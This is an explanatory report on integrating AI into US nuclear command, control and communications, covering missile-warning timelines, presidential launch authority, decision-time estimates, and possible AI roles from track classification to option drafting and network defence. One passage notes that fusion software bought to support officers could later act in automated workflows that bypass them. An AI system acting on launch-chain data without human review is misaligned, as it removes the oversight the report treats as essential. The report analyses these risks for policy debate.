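# AI in Nuclear Launch Decisions: Warning Time, Human Authority and Developers' Safety Limits During an Attack

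## From missile warning to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the system of sensors, people, procedures and links through which a state detects an attack and orders, or withholds, the use of nuclear weapons. The American system is old, and by some estimates it has 250 separate parts on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on NC3. The Pentagon is now replacing many of those parts. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the country's nuclear forces, plans to use artificial intelligence in the new system "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". Some once-hypothetical questions are therefore now practical: what AI could usefully do in the minutes after a missile warning, what it should never do, and whether the government or the company that built the model sets the limits.

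The US nuclear command system must meet two demands, which Cortino and Murphy (2026) call the "always/never" requirement in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*. The forces must always be able to carry out a launch the president orders, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order. These demands are in tension because every lock that stops an unauthorised launch could also block an authorised one.

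### Detecting a launch

A ballistic missile burns its engines for only the first few minutes of flight, and the exhaust is extremely hot. Satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System detect this heat from high orbits and send the data straight to the ground. Later, while the warheads coast through space, large radars detect and track them. The main network has five radar sites, in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists study of US launch authority, explains that computers use the radar tracks to estimate where the missiles came from and where they will land.

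Because the satellites and radars work on different physical principles, one can expose the other's false alarms. Sunlight reflected off a cloud may fool a heat sensor, but it produces no radar echo. Published accounts differ on how binding this cross-check is. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) says the US system raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected a threat. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's nuclear handbook, says only that two sources help to clarify the situation and give an assessment the highest possible credibility.

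In a timeline of a Russian attack published by the disarmament group Global Zero (2020), warning teams must give their commanders a first statement of confidence in the warning about four minutes after launch. Knight-Boyle estimates that radar first detects an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) roughly ten minutes after launch. If both figures are right, the first report can rest on satellite data alone.

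The data go to three places: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command in Colorado; STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. The Department of Defense divides the work there into four steps:

1. Surveillance: the sensors detect an event and report it.
2. Correlation: analysts and software combine the reports with each other and with intelligence.
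3. Warning: staff look at automated displays and then speak to the sensor sites to check that the information is valid.
4. Assessment: commanders estimate how likely it is that an attack is under way.

For an attack on North America, the last step combines the sensor data with the NORAD commander's judgement of whether the data are credible. In the Global Zero timeline, the first assessment is expressed as no, medium or high confidence.

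### The conference and the president

If confidence in the warning is high enough, the military convenes an emergency conference over secure lines. Robert Kehler, a retired general who once commanded STRATCOM, told Knight-Boyle that advisers normally try to confirm what is happening first, then more senior people join, and the president joins last, if at all. In a massive surprise attack, the officers in charge would probably bring the president into the call immediately. Some top advisers might be unreachable, and the president does not have to wait for them.

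When the discussion turns to nuclear options, the call becomes a formal decision conference to select, authenticate and pass on an order. The president picks from a "black book" of strike plans that officers have prepared and lawyers have reviewed in advance. Jimmy Carter complained that the original was too dense to use in a hurry, and planners cut it down to a list that a military aide to Bill Clinton later compared to a "Denny's breakfast menu". The president can also wait to see whether anything lands. STRATCOM can write a new plan during a crisis if it involves only a few weapons, but it would not have time to build a large one around new objectives.

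The choice belongs to the president alone. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president needs no agreement from the military or Congress to order a launch, and neither can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" but not in the chain of command. The president's sole authority dates from a 1948 National Security Council policy, and the Pentagon restated it in 2024. John F. Kennedy told the Danish foreign minister in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to have this power, and that the president held it only because of history.

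Defenders of sole authority usually argue that a president who had to win a vote could not respond to a surprise attack before it landed, and that an enemy who knew this might be more tempted to launch one. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said the system is "designed for speed and decisiveness. It's not designed to debate the decision." Critics object that the decision then depends on one person's state of mind at the time. In a poll that Knight-Boyle cites, 61% of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with the arrangement.

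The one legal check on a launch order is that officers must refuse it if it is illegal. The laws of war require a strike to be necessary, proportionate and aimed at legitimate targets. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to more consultation and a changed order rather than an outright refusal. The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes cases where the president wakes the military from cases where the military wakes the president. When the president calls unprompted, there is no deadline, and the officers can ask what is going on and bring in other people. The check is weaker when the military calls with missiles already in the air, because there is very little time to do this.

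### Sending the order

A military aide stays close to the president at all times with a briefcase, the "football", which holds the strike options. Knight-Boyle reports that it also contains secure communications equipment, but the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* describes only plans and options, with no communications gear. The president also has a plastic card, the "biscuit", printed with a code that proves to the command centre that the person giving the order is the president. The code does not set off the weapons, although people often assume it does.

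Officers at the command centre then turn the order into an encrypted Emergency Action Message, reportedly only about 150 characters long. It contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that prove the order is genuine and codes that unlock the weapons. Sending it could take as little as a minute. Launch crews take a sealed card from a safe and compare its codes with those in the message. If the codes match, the crews carry out the order.

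ICBM crews work in pairs, with five pairs to each squadron of 50 missiles. At the set time, each pair turns its keys, which counts as one vote to launch. Two votes are enough, so the missiles would launch even if the other six officers refused. On a submarine, a launch reportedly takes four people, including the captain, and about 15 minutes of preparation. Nobody can recall or disarm either type of missile after launch.

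If an attack knocks out the fixed command centres, two kinds of aircraft can take over. The E-4B is a converted Boeing 747 that serves as a flying command post for the president and the defense secretary. The E-6B can relay orders to submarines and bombers, and can itself launch the land-based missiles.

### Which weapons would survive an attack

The United States has three types of long-range nuclear force, known as the "triad". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on strategic nuclear forces lists 400 Minuteman III missiles spread over 450 silos in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota; 14 Ohio-class submarines, each with 20 missiles; and 20 B-2 and 74 B-52 bombers.

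They differ enormously in how well they would ride out a first strike. Silos do not move, and an attacker can find out in advance where they are. If accurate warheads are on the way, the only means of saving a silo missile is to fire it, and this is where most of the pressure for a quick decision comes from. Bombers on a runway are easy targets too, but they can take off early in a crisis, and their crews can still turn back, which no missile can. Submarines at sea are very hard to find. The Pentagon's 2010 review of nuclear policy called them "the most survivable leg" of the triad. They also carry most of the warheads: 981 of the 1,420 in a September 2022 count under New START, the arms treaty with Russia that expired in February 2026. (The treaty counted each bomber as a single warhead, so the submarines' true share is somewhat lower.)

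A president could lose every silo and still retaliate with submarines, which mostly removes the need to decide in minutes, but a surviving submarine still needs an order. Seawater blocks most radio signals, so the Navy reaches its submarines through very-low-frequency transmitters at about ten fixed sites, with the E-6B aircraft as a backup. The Congressional Research Service ranks damage to the command system above the loss of the weapons themselves as a reason a president might want to respond before the warheads land. Cortino and Murphy add that experts often doubt how much of the communications network would keep working after an attack. The argument for haste therefore depends heavily on how well these links would survive an attack, and that information is largely secret.

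### Who decides elsewhere

Less is public about the other nuclear powers. Saltini and colleagues note that Russia, like the United States, runs a vast Cold War system under a single decision-maker, and Russia's published doctrine reserves the decision to the president. The defence minister and the chief of the general staff reportedly have their own nuclear briefcases, and it is unclear from outside whether an order can go through without them. In China, authority lies with the Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping, but Beijing has published very little about how the commission would decide quickly. The British prime minister and the French president each have sole authority to order a launch. Each new British prime minister also writes sealed letters to the commanders of the missile submarines, with instructions in case an attack destroys the government.

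### What is already automatic

Computers have been part of the American chain from missile warning to launch order since the 1950s, and they already perform many of its tasks. Saltini and colleagues give the fullest public list of these tasks, though much of the system is secret and they inferred some of the list from open documents. Software raises an alert when a heat signature or flight path crosses a preset threshold. It calculates each missile's trajectory, likely impact point and time remaining, and checks the tracks against intelligence databases to help judge whether the alarm is real. Other programs track which forces are ready and present options to commanders. After a person has made the decision, software can also compose the coded message.

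The chain still needs people at four points. Officers judge whether the warning is real, the president decides how to respond, command centre staff confirm the president's identity and send the order, and crews check the codes and turn the keys. US policy is to keep a human "in the loop" for the actions that inform and execute the president's decision.

### Three kinds of software

People use "AI" for programs that have very little in common, so an argument about one kind often makes no sense for another.

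The oldest kind follows fixed rules. An engineer specifies that a signal above a certain strength triggers an alert, or programs in the physics of a falling warhead. The same input produces the same output, and an investigator can trace exactly why afterwards. The program goes wrong when something happens that the engineer did not think of. Most of the automation just described appears to be of this kind, and many people would not call it AI.

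A machine-learning program learns to classify sensor data from many examples, adjusting its internal numbers until it sorts them well, instead of following rules written by engineers. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing such software for the US Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, with the aim of reducing false tracks. Such a program does one narrow job and typically returns a label or a probability. It can detect patterns that no engineer would have written down, but its accuracy depends on the quality of its examples, and its answers are much harder to explain than those of a program that follows written rules.

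Large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. This enables them to summarise reports, answer questions or draft a list of options. They are far more flexible than a missile classifier, but they can state something false as confidently as something true, and they may answer the same question differently the second time. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is over models of this kind.

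Outsiders cannot easily tell how close language models have come to the launch chain. Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that the integration of cutting-edge AI into NC3 is already under way, and they point to agreements that let US nuclear weapons laboratories test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But those agreements cover research tasks and the study of risks, which are far removed from using a chatbot in the warning centre.

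## How much time there is to decide

An ICBM takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States, but the president would not have half an hour to think. The warning teams, the staff who set up the emergency conference and the launch crews all use up part of the flight. Decision time is whatever they leave:

*decision time = flight time − detection − assessment − convening − order and launch*

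Detection is the time from the enemy's launch until a sensor picks it up. Assessment is the time from then until officers report how confident they are in the warning. Convening is the time it takes to get the president on the line and explain the situation. The last term is the time from the president's choice until the American missiles are out of their silos. It counts toward the sum only if the president wants to fire those missiles before the incoming warheads can destroy them.

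### An attack with land-based missiles

The most detailed public figures are in the Global Zero timeline, *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), which gives a time for every step. Bruce Blair was a former missile launch officer who became a critic of the whole system. In his timeline, a satellite detects the rockets' exhaust one minute after launch, and the warning teams report their confidence by minute 4. Staff then spend about five minutes getting the president and any advisers they can reach onto a call. The STRATCOM commander has roughly one minute to describe the threat and the options, including the likely civilian deaths in Russia, and to recommend a response.

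The president deliberates from minute 10 to minute 17. Verifying the president's identity, writing the order and sending it takes until minute 20. Crews need two more minutes to check the order and unlock the missiles, which then leave their silos in a pre-programmed sequence lasting five minutes. The first Russian warheads land at about minute 27. Subtracting the 10 minutes before deliberation and the 10 minutes after it leaves 7 minutes to decide, or 10 if the warheads take the full half hour.

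Other estimates range from 2 to 10 minutes. The Congressional Research Service reports that analysts expect less than 10 minutes. Blair gave a maximum of 10 minutes in The Japan Times (2017) and roughly 6 in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*. A timeline from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington group that works on nuclear risks, leaves "at best 2-3 minutes".

The sources also disagree about how long individual steps take. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis estimates that the launch process for silo missiles takes two minutes, whereas Blair estimates that the first missiles leave five minutes after the president decides and the last ones after ten. According to a 1975 RAND report that the National Security Archive (2019) lists among its declassified documents, the missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the decision. The real procedures are secret, so it is hard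 to tell which estimate is closest.

In Blair's timeline, the ground radars confirm the attack between minutes 10 and 15, while the president is already deliberating. A president who sensibly waited for this second kind of sensor might then have two minutes left to decide. The advisers on the line may not help much, since by Blair's account they only listen unless the president asks for their views.

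### Submarine missiles and hypersonic gliders

A submarine can fire from much closer. Its missile takes about 12 minutes to travel 2,000 kilometres on an ordinary ballistic arc. It can also fly a depressed trajectory, a lower and flatter path that uses more energy but takes less time. At 6 kilometres per second, it would cover the same distance in about 7 minutes, including a minute or so lost while it accelerates. Gronlund and Wright (1992) warned in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs* (submarine-launched ballistic missiles) that such flights would take about as long as an ICBM takes to launch.

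The table applies Blair's American delays to all three attacks.

| Minutes | ICBM | Submarine missile, ordinary arc | Submarine missile, depressed trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 27 | 12 | 7 |
| Detection | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Assessment | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Convening and briefing | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Order and launch | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| **Left for the decision** | **7** | **−8** | **−13** |

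A negative number means that warheads would land before the last American missile left its silo, even if the president decided instantly. Using Lewis's two minutes for order and launch instead of Blair's ten raises the decision time in the ordinary submarine attack only to zero.

The silos may be safer from this kind of attack than the table implies. A hardened silo is difficult to destroy without a very accurate hit, and missiles tend to be less accurate when they fly low. The targets that Gronlund and Wright found within reach, at up to about 2,000 kilometres, were bomber bases. An attacker would more likely use submarines against airfields, command centres and Washington while slower ICBMs flew towards the silos, so the president could be dead before the deadline for launching the silo missiles. In *Depressed Trajectories* (1982), the CIA judged that the Soviet Union was more likely to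 move a few submarines closer to the American coast than to fly depressed trajectories, and that flight times would then be longer than the theoretical minimum.

Hypersonic gliders change the time to decide less than their name suggests. A rocket accelerates the glider, which then steers through the upper atmosphere without an engine. "Hypersonic" only means faster than five times the speed of sound, and ICBM warheads travel at more than twenty times the speed of sound. At the minimum hypersonic speed, a glider would take nearly two hours to fly 10,000 kilometres. To match an ICBM's half hour, it has to average about 5.5 kilometres per second, with air drag slowing it the whole way. Over such a distance it probably saves no more than a few minutes, if any. Wright (2023) compares gliders with manoeuvring warheads on depressed-trajectory missiles, which could do much the same job.

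The glider's main advantage is that it flies low. An ordinary ICBM warhead climbs more than 1,000 kilometres, so it rises above a radar's horizon early. A glider at an altitude of 40 kilometres stays below the horizon until it is about 800 kilometres from the radar, or two to three minutes away. Infrared satellites would still detect the rocket launch, so the first alarm would come just as early, but radar confirmation would come later, perhaps after the president had to decide.

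Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) were more pessimistic in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required. They wrote that neither the radars nor the satellites were well placed to detect and identify fast manoeuvring vehicles or cruise missiles. Cruise missiles are slow, but Blair expected stealthy ones launched from submarines near the coast to escape detection for their entire flight. If they did, there would be no warning and therefore no time to decide before they hit.

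### Firing before or after impact

Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. Definitions of launch under attack vary. The Nuclear Threat Initiative uses it to mean the same thing, while other writers reserve it for a launch after the attack is certain or after the first warheads have exploded. Chambers and colleagues thought both terms had too many unwanted associations and used "employ before destruction" instead.

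The alternative is to absorb the strike before retaliating, which planners call "riding out" the attack. The country then works out what happened and responds with whatever has survived. That might take hours or days.

US policy keeps all of these options open. The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) states that the country can launch during an ongoing nuclear attack but "does not depend on a launch-under-attack policy" for a credible response. It also instructs the Pentagon to keep reducing any pressure to launch while under attack. But the ICBMs stay on daily alert, ready to launch under attack. Critics say this amounts to a launch-on-warning policy in practice. Ford's *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (2010) traces that charge through the debates after the Cold War.

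The Pentagon is revising its guidance on nuclear use. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), the review will put more weight on limited strikes in regional wars and may drop some missions for long-range forces. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, leads the review with Admiral Richard Correll, head of STRATCOM.

### "Time is short, so AI is needed"

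The argument for putting AI into this process sounds almost too obvious to spell out, but it has several steps:

1. In a nuclear attack, the president would have only minutes.
2. The president would have to decide within those minutes whether to fire.
3. Software could do much of the work that uses up the rest of the flight.
4. The president would get the minutes that the software saved.

The first step is true only of a massive strike on American nuclear forces, which Chambers and colleagues call the least likely of the cases they studied. They think a president would most likely face a nuclear decision after an enemy had used a nuclear weapon in a regional war. The president would then be under pressure to respond within hours or a few days, because the enemy might strike again or the allies might lose heart, but would have no fixed deadline. Colby also rates a regional nuclear war as a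 greater danger than a surprise mass strike, according to Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026).

Planners can't ignore a massive strike, since it would threaten the country's existence. But a system designed for a ten-minute decision could easily work badly in the more likely cases. A president with two days to decide needs to know what the enemy intended and how allies will react, and faster missile warning does little to help with that.

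### Where the deadline comes from

The second step is the weakest. Only the silo missiles create the deadline, since the submarines could still retaliate the next day.

Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, proposed removing the deadline by taking away the president's option to launch on warning. He also proposed ruling out first use of nuclear weapons and building a command system that could survive an attack and retaliate. William Perry, defense secretary under Bill Clinton, went further and called for scrapping the silo missiles. Perry had been more cautious in 2009, when he co-chaired a commission on nuclear posture that rejected de-alerting (physical changes that make missiles take hours or days to fire). The commission recommended finding ways to give both the American and Russian presidents more time to decide.

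Chambers and colleagues defend the prompt option, and they have several arguments that do not all support the same thing.

An attacker has to hit hundreds of silos spread over several thousand square miles. Without them, a fairly small number of warheads could destroy the bomber bases and the submarines in port. This is a decent reason to have silos, but not to launch the missiles in a hurry, because a silo uses up the attacker's warheads whether or not anyone launches from it.

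They also warn that de-alerted missiles would make a crisis more dangerous, because each side would rush to get its missiles ready again and the side that was ahead might be tempted to strike first. That seems right, but the objection applies only to physical changes to the missiles. A president could decide never to fire on warning without altering the missiles at all. Chambers and colleagues reply that rivals would probably find out and that deterrence would suffer. Russia could be more confident of destroying the silo missiles before they launched, and it would no longer have to fear a president with minutes to decide and hundreds of weapons ready to fire.

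This last point has some force, but how much depends on whether Russia would ever risk a first strike knowing that the submarines would survive it. Chambers and colleagues think Russia would almost certainly fail to destroy most of the American force unless it got dramatically better at hunting submarines. They also note that successive administrations have had a policy not to rely on launch on warning for deterrence. The option therefore adds something to a deterrent that is already strong, but it also creates a small chance of launching in response to an attack that isn't happening. Chambers and colleagues call the chance of a massive launch on a false alarm "extremely low". If they are right, the option might be worth keeping, but no one can reliably measure how much it adds to deterrence or how likely it is to cause a mistaken launch.

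The best reason to hurry is still that an attack might destroy the command system and kill the president within minutes. Chambers and colleagues make a command network that can survive an attack one of their main recommendations, and Blair, from the other camp, wanted one too. Better communications would ease the pressure to decide quickly without changing the warning software, and would be worth having whether or not the United States kept its silo missiles.

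### How many minutes software could save

A president who wants to fire before impact must do so within the incoming missiles' flight time, which software can't change. Detection already takes only a minute, and even a perfect detection system would add only "seconds or minutes", according to Chambers and colleagues. Most of the launch time goes to crews checking codes and missiles leaving their silos in sequence. Software might still shorten assessment and convening, which together take 9 minutes in Blair's timeline.

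If software made both steps instantaneous, a president facing an ICBM attack would have 16 minutes to decide instead of 7. In an ordinary submarine attack, the president would have one minute instead of being eight minutes short. In a depressed-trajectory attack, where time is shortest, the president would still be four minutes short, so AI would help least there.

The real gain would be well below 9 minutes. Someone still has to wake the president and find the defense secretary, and people need time to understand what they hear. Software also can't speed up radar confirmation, because the radars can't detect the warheads until they come over the horizon. A gain of two or three minutes seems a fair guess. That is a large addition to 7 minutes, but if it came before radar confirmation, the president would have data from only one kind of sensor during the extra time.

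Better displays look more promising for gaining time than faster detection. Chambers and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a president in the most rushed case would probably get the news by voice or video call, with poorer visual aids than presidents get for a hurricane. The Air Force was then developing a tool to show the situation on a screen. Understanding the situation in one minute instead of three would give the president two more minutes to decide, provided the tool works in every location and its data are right.

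However, the cheapest improvements that Chambers and colleagues recommend are regular exercises and a handbook that sets out in advance who needs to know what, neither of which has much to do with software. Most senior advisers have barely practised for a nuclear decision, so they would be learning the vocabulary during the emergency. Chambers and colleagues also expect to gain more time from noticing an enemy's preparations before any launch than from upgrading the sensors that detect one. An intelligence warning that comes a day earlier adds far more time than software could save between launch and impact. AI may well be useful for detecting those preparations, because analysts would have time to check its conclusions.

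### Whether rivals would speed up too

Any minutes AI saves could give the president more time to decide, but a military could also use them to launch sooner or to keep a prompt launch possible as enemy missiles get faster.

The first warning radars are a precedent, because the extra minutes they provided created a new option to fire quickly and a new deadline for using it. Before them, a country could only strike first or ride out an attack. In 1959 the White House science adviser Jerome Wiesner pointed out that detecting a Soviet launch early would give the United States time to fire its missiles "before they are destroyed", according to documents at the National Security Archive. The radars then gave about fifteen minutes' notice and, with it, a basic ability to launch on warning.

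Shorter flight times also pushed planners toward firing on warning. A 1968 history by Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and ICBMs, called it the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at the silos. By the 1980s the option was part of the American war plan. This is a single case from another era, but it suggests that planners who get more time won't necessarily leave it for reflection.

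AI could set off something similar. Suppose Russia learns that American software now assesses a warning in 30 seconds instead of three minutes. Russian planners can't observe whether the president would use the time saved to think, so they would be prudent to assume that an American launch could come sooner. They might respond by speeding up their own warning and launch procedures. Each leader would then face a rival who might act faster, and each side would have less time to catch the other's mistakes, so better software might not give either leader more time to think.

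Some of this is deliberate. Chambers and colleagues want enemies to expect a quick response, because an enemy who counts on American hesitation may be bolder. But if the United States advertises its speed to deter rivals, it should expect them to plan for a fast response.

There is little evidence on how rivals would react. The closest is a survey experiment in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), which asked British members of parliament and members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening a nuclear attack on any NATO country that came to help. Respondents found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when it would be carried out automatically. The experiment tested automatic launch, a far more drastic step than faster warning software, and respondents gave way rather than acting faster. But it does show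 that people judge a nuclear rival differently once they believe a machine is involved.

A more survivable force can reassure a rival. If the United States can clearly wait and still retaliate, the rival gains little by striking quickly and has less reason to fear a hasty American launch. Faster software doesn't offer that reassurance unless the rival can see how the United States will use the time saved, and nobody has proposed a convincing way to show this.

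So far the Pentagon doesn't seem to be rushing to put AI into nuclear operations. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that this work is "clearly taking a back seat" to the use of AI in intelligence analysis, planning and office work, although it continues in areas such as the cybersecurity of the command system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2026) warns in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that the integration has begun before the safeguards to manage it exist. Both could be right, since even a slow programme can introduce AI before the necessary safeguards are ready.

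## What AI can do between the sensor and the order

AI could do six jobs between a missile warning and a launch order. It could classify the objects that sensors track, spot faulty sensors, combine different sources of information, estimate what the enemy intends, draw up options for the president, and defend the networks that connect all of this. The first two are the easiest to justify, because they involve physical questions and engineers can check the answers. Estimating intent and drawing up options are much harder to justify, because experts can disagree about the right answer even years later.

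Little is publicly known about which AI tools are already in service. The evidence is mostly development projects and requests for proposals, which fits Scharre and Depp's judgement that nuclear uses are a low priority compared with other military uses of AI. STRATCOM wants AI to speed up human decisions, but all six jobs could serve that aim.

### Classifying tracks

A tracking program uses measurements of an object to estimate whether it is a missile, as Northrop Grumman's software for the Space Force was meant to do. Agahi also describes a method that compares the heat from a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles.

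Engineers have a lot of real data for this job. Countries regularly test missiles and launch space rockets, and recent wars have added many more examples. The program is weakest on whatever those examples leave out, such as a new type of missile or an old one on an unusual path.

Any program that removes false tracks will sometimes remove a real one. Engineers choose the minimum score a track needs to be kept, and raising it means fewer false tracks but more missed missiles. Either error could be disastrous, so it seems safer to keep a doubtful track on the screen with a low score than to delete it.

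### Spotting faulty sensors

Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. Agahi suggests that AI could check a sensor's readings for odd patterns and warn operators when an alert comes from faulty equipment rather than an enemy. This is probably the least controversial use of AI between the sensor and the order. Sensors run all day and sometimes break, so the AI can be trained on real faults, and a technician can inspect the equipment afterwards to see whether the warning was correct.

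A program trained only on peacetime readings might classify a real attack as a malfunction, because hundreds of simultaneous launches would look nothing like its training data. An enemy who jammed or damaged a satellite just before attacking would also produce readings that look like a fault. Operators therefore need confirmation from a second sensor before they dismiss an alarm that the program has classified as a malfunction.

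### Combining sources

Data fusion software could take over more of the work of matching satellite, radar and intelligence data, and show officers one picture instead of several. The clearest public plan is the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request for proposals from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. Proposals are due by 24 September 2026.

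DIU wants software that takes in live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports. The software should separate objects that are close together, which existing tools struggle to do, and identify who or what caused each event. Results should appear on screen within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. Each result should come with a confidence score, the reasoning behind it and a record of where the data came from.

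This is a list of capabilities to buy, not a working system, and it doesn't mention nuclear command. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) treats it as a missile-defence project, alongside partnerships between Northrop Grumman and the AI company Camgian and between BAE and Scale AI. But missile defence and nuclear warning use many of the same satellites and radars, so software bought for one could easily be used for the other.

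Five seconds is far less than the three minutes that Blair's timeline allows for assessment. But officers spend much of the assessment talking to the sensor sites and deciding whether they believe the data, and faster processing won't save that time unless officers are willing to skip those conversations.

Fusion can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose a satellite alert is ten times more likely when there is a real launch than when there isn't, and the same is true of an intelligence report. If the two are independent, together they favour a launch by a hundred to one. But if an analyst wrote the report because of the alert, the report adds no new evidence, and the ratio is still ten to one. Software that treats the two as independent would overstate the evidence tenfold here, which is why DIU's demand for a record of the data's origins matters more than its demand for speed.

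DIU also leaves open who would act on the alerts. It wants them to work with an analyst in the loop, with a human on the loop or in "automated workflows", and some of the output would go directly to other machines. Software first used to support an officer's judgement could later bypass the officer without anyone buying a new system.

### Judging intent

Sensors can detect a missile launch without showing whether it is a test, an accident, a limited strike or the start of a massive attack. A program that estimates intent would need the sensor tracks plus intercepted messages, public statements, and information about troop movements and the state of the crisis. It might then return a ranked list of explanations.

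Agahi doubts that AI has enough grasp of the political and military context to do this well. Language models weaken that objection a little, since they can quickly read an enormous amount of political reporting. But the main difficulty is that leaders hide their intentions and sometimes change their minds, and many warlike preparations have a defensive explanation. A country that sends its bombers into the air might be about to attack, or might be trying to save them from an attack it fears, and the data look the same in both cases.

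Developers also have difficulty learning from the mistakes of a program that predicts attacks. If it predicts an attack and none comes, the program may have been wrong, or the enemy may have backed down. The developers may never find out which, so they can't correct the program as they would correct a bad missile classifier.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative expects AI to influence how leaders assess an adversary's intentions. It says parts of the nuclear enterprise already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support, but does not name a system that judges intent in the warning centres. A more realistic near-term use is probably summarising intelligence each day in the weeks before a launch.

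### Drawing up options

A planning program takes in information about the threat, the condition of the country's own forces and existing plans. It returns a list of possible responses, perhaps with estimated casualties and a recommended order. Older software already presents options to commanders, and newer AI agents could also write new ones.

The US military is developing AI to give commanders target options in non-nuclear war. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, reports on one such tool and on persistent concerns about how to govern software agents. No public information connects the tool to nuclear weapons.

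A faster planning tool could be useful in a regional nuclear war, where the president might want a small nuclear strike that isn't in the black book, or a conventional strike instead. AI might let STRATCOM compare more such plans during a crisis. But even if software writes a new plan in seconds, someone still has to check its targets, intelligence and legality, which would use up most of the time saved.

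Agahi cites the 2026 war against Iran, in which the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets. On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Agahi presents the strike as a warning about trusting AI-generated assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. Whatever the software's share of the blame, faster targeting leaves people less time to notice errors in the intelligence.

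Ranking plans adds another problem because it requires a standard. One plan may destroy more silos, another may kill fewer civilians, and a third may be less likely to provoke a second strike. In an ordinary planning program, someone has to write down how much each of these factors counts, and critics can object to the numbers. A language model can rank the plans without anyone having chosen those numbers, and its stated reasons may not reveal how much each factor counted.

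### Defending the networks

Security software checks network traffic, login records and program behaviour for signs of an intruder. It can alert a person or block the activity automatically. This is the only nuclear use of AI that Scharre and Depp describe as still making progress.

The case for using AI to defend nuclear command networks against hackers is strong. A hacker who fed false data into the warning system could cause a false alarm, and one who cut the links to the forces could stop a real order from reaching them. Such attacks also move so quickly that waiting for a person to respond may be a mistake. Developers have many real intrusions to learn from, although most happened on ordinary networks, which are very different from a nuclear command system with parts that are decades old.

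The "always/never" requirement makes automatic blocking risky. On an office network, software that shuts down a rarely used backup link because of an unusual message will usually cause only inconvenience, but in a nuclear crisis it could block a genuine order. Alerts and automatic repairs are therefore easier to justify than a program that can cut communications.

The AI also gives attackers another target. They could tamper with its training data or learn what kind of activity it ignores. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that the people who build the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand the models. Either group could therefore miss a weakness that the other would notice.

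### No real attacks to learn from

No country has launched a nuclear missile attack on another. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, use the term "0-n problem" for the lack of nuclear wars to study. The problem is as serious for warning software as it is for the war games they write about.

A program that always answered "no attack" would have been right every time so far. High accuracy on historical data is therefore no evidence that a program would recognise an attack.

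Engineers can partly get around the lack of recordings of a real attack by dividing an attack into parts. They can train a program to recognise a missile using recordings of single launches. But they need to simulate a mass attack, because they have no recording of hundreds of missiles launched together while the enemy jams radars, breaks into networks and perhaps sets off a nuclear explosion in space to blind the satellites. DIU lists the ability to generate or use such artificial data among the things that would set a bid apart.

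A simulation contains only what its designers thought of. A model trained on simulated Russian attacks learns the designers' idea of a Russian attack, and testing it on more of the same measures how well it learned that idea. Suppose the model detects all 1,000 simulated attacks in a test. A common rule of thumb gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence:

*3 ÷ number of tests = 3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3%*

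This result applies only to attacks generated by the same simulator. If Russia attacks in a way the designers left out, the true miss rate is unknown.

False alarms are easier to measure, because every day of peacetime provides more data. But in a crisis, both sides move forces, fly unusual routes and interfere with each other's sensors, so a program with very few false alarms in peacetime could have many more when they matter most.

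Confidence scores have the same weakness. A weather forecaster can check whether it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, but nobody can check a 70% chance of nuclear attack this way. A system's score may be reliable for "this is a missile" and its score for "this is an attack" almost meaningless, yet the two would look equally precise on a screen.

### Language models in simulated crises

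Language models have no nuclear wars to learn from, only what people have written about the subject. Researchers have tested how the models behave in imaginary crises, usually because a model's summaries and suggestions might reach the people who could launch missiles, rather than because anyone plans to let a model launch them.

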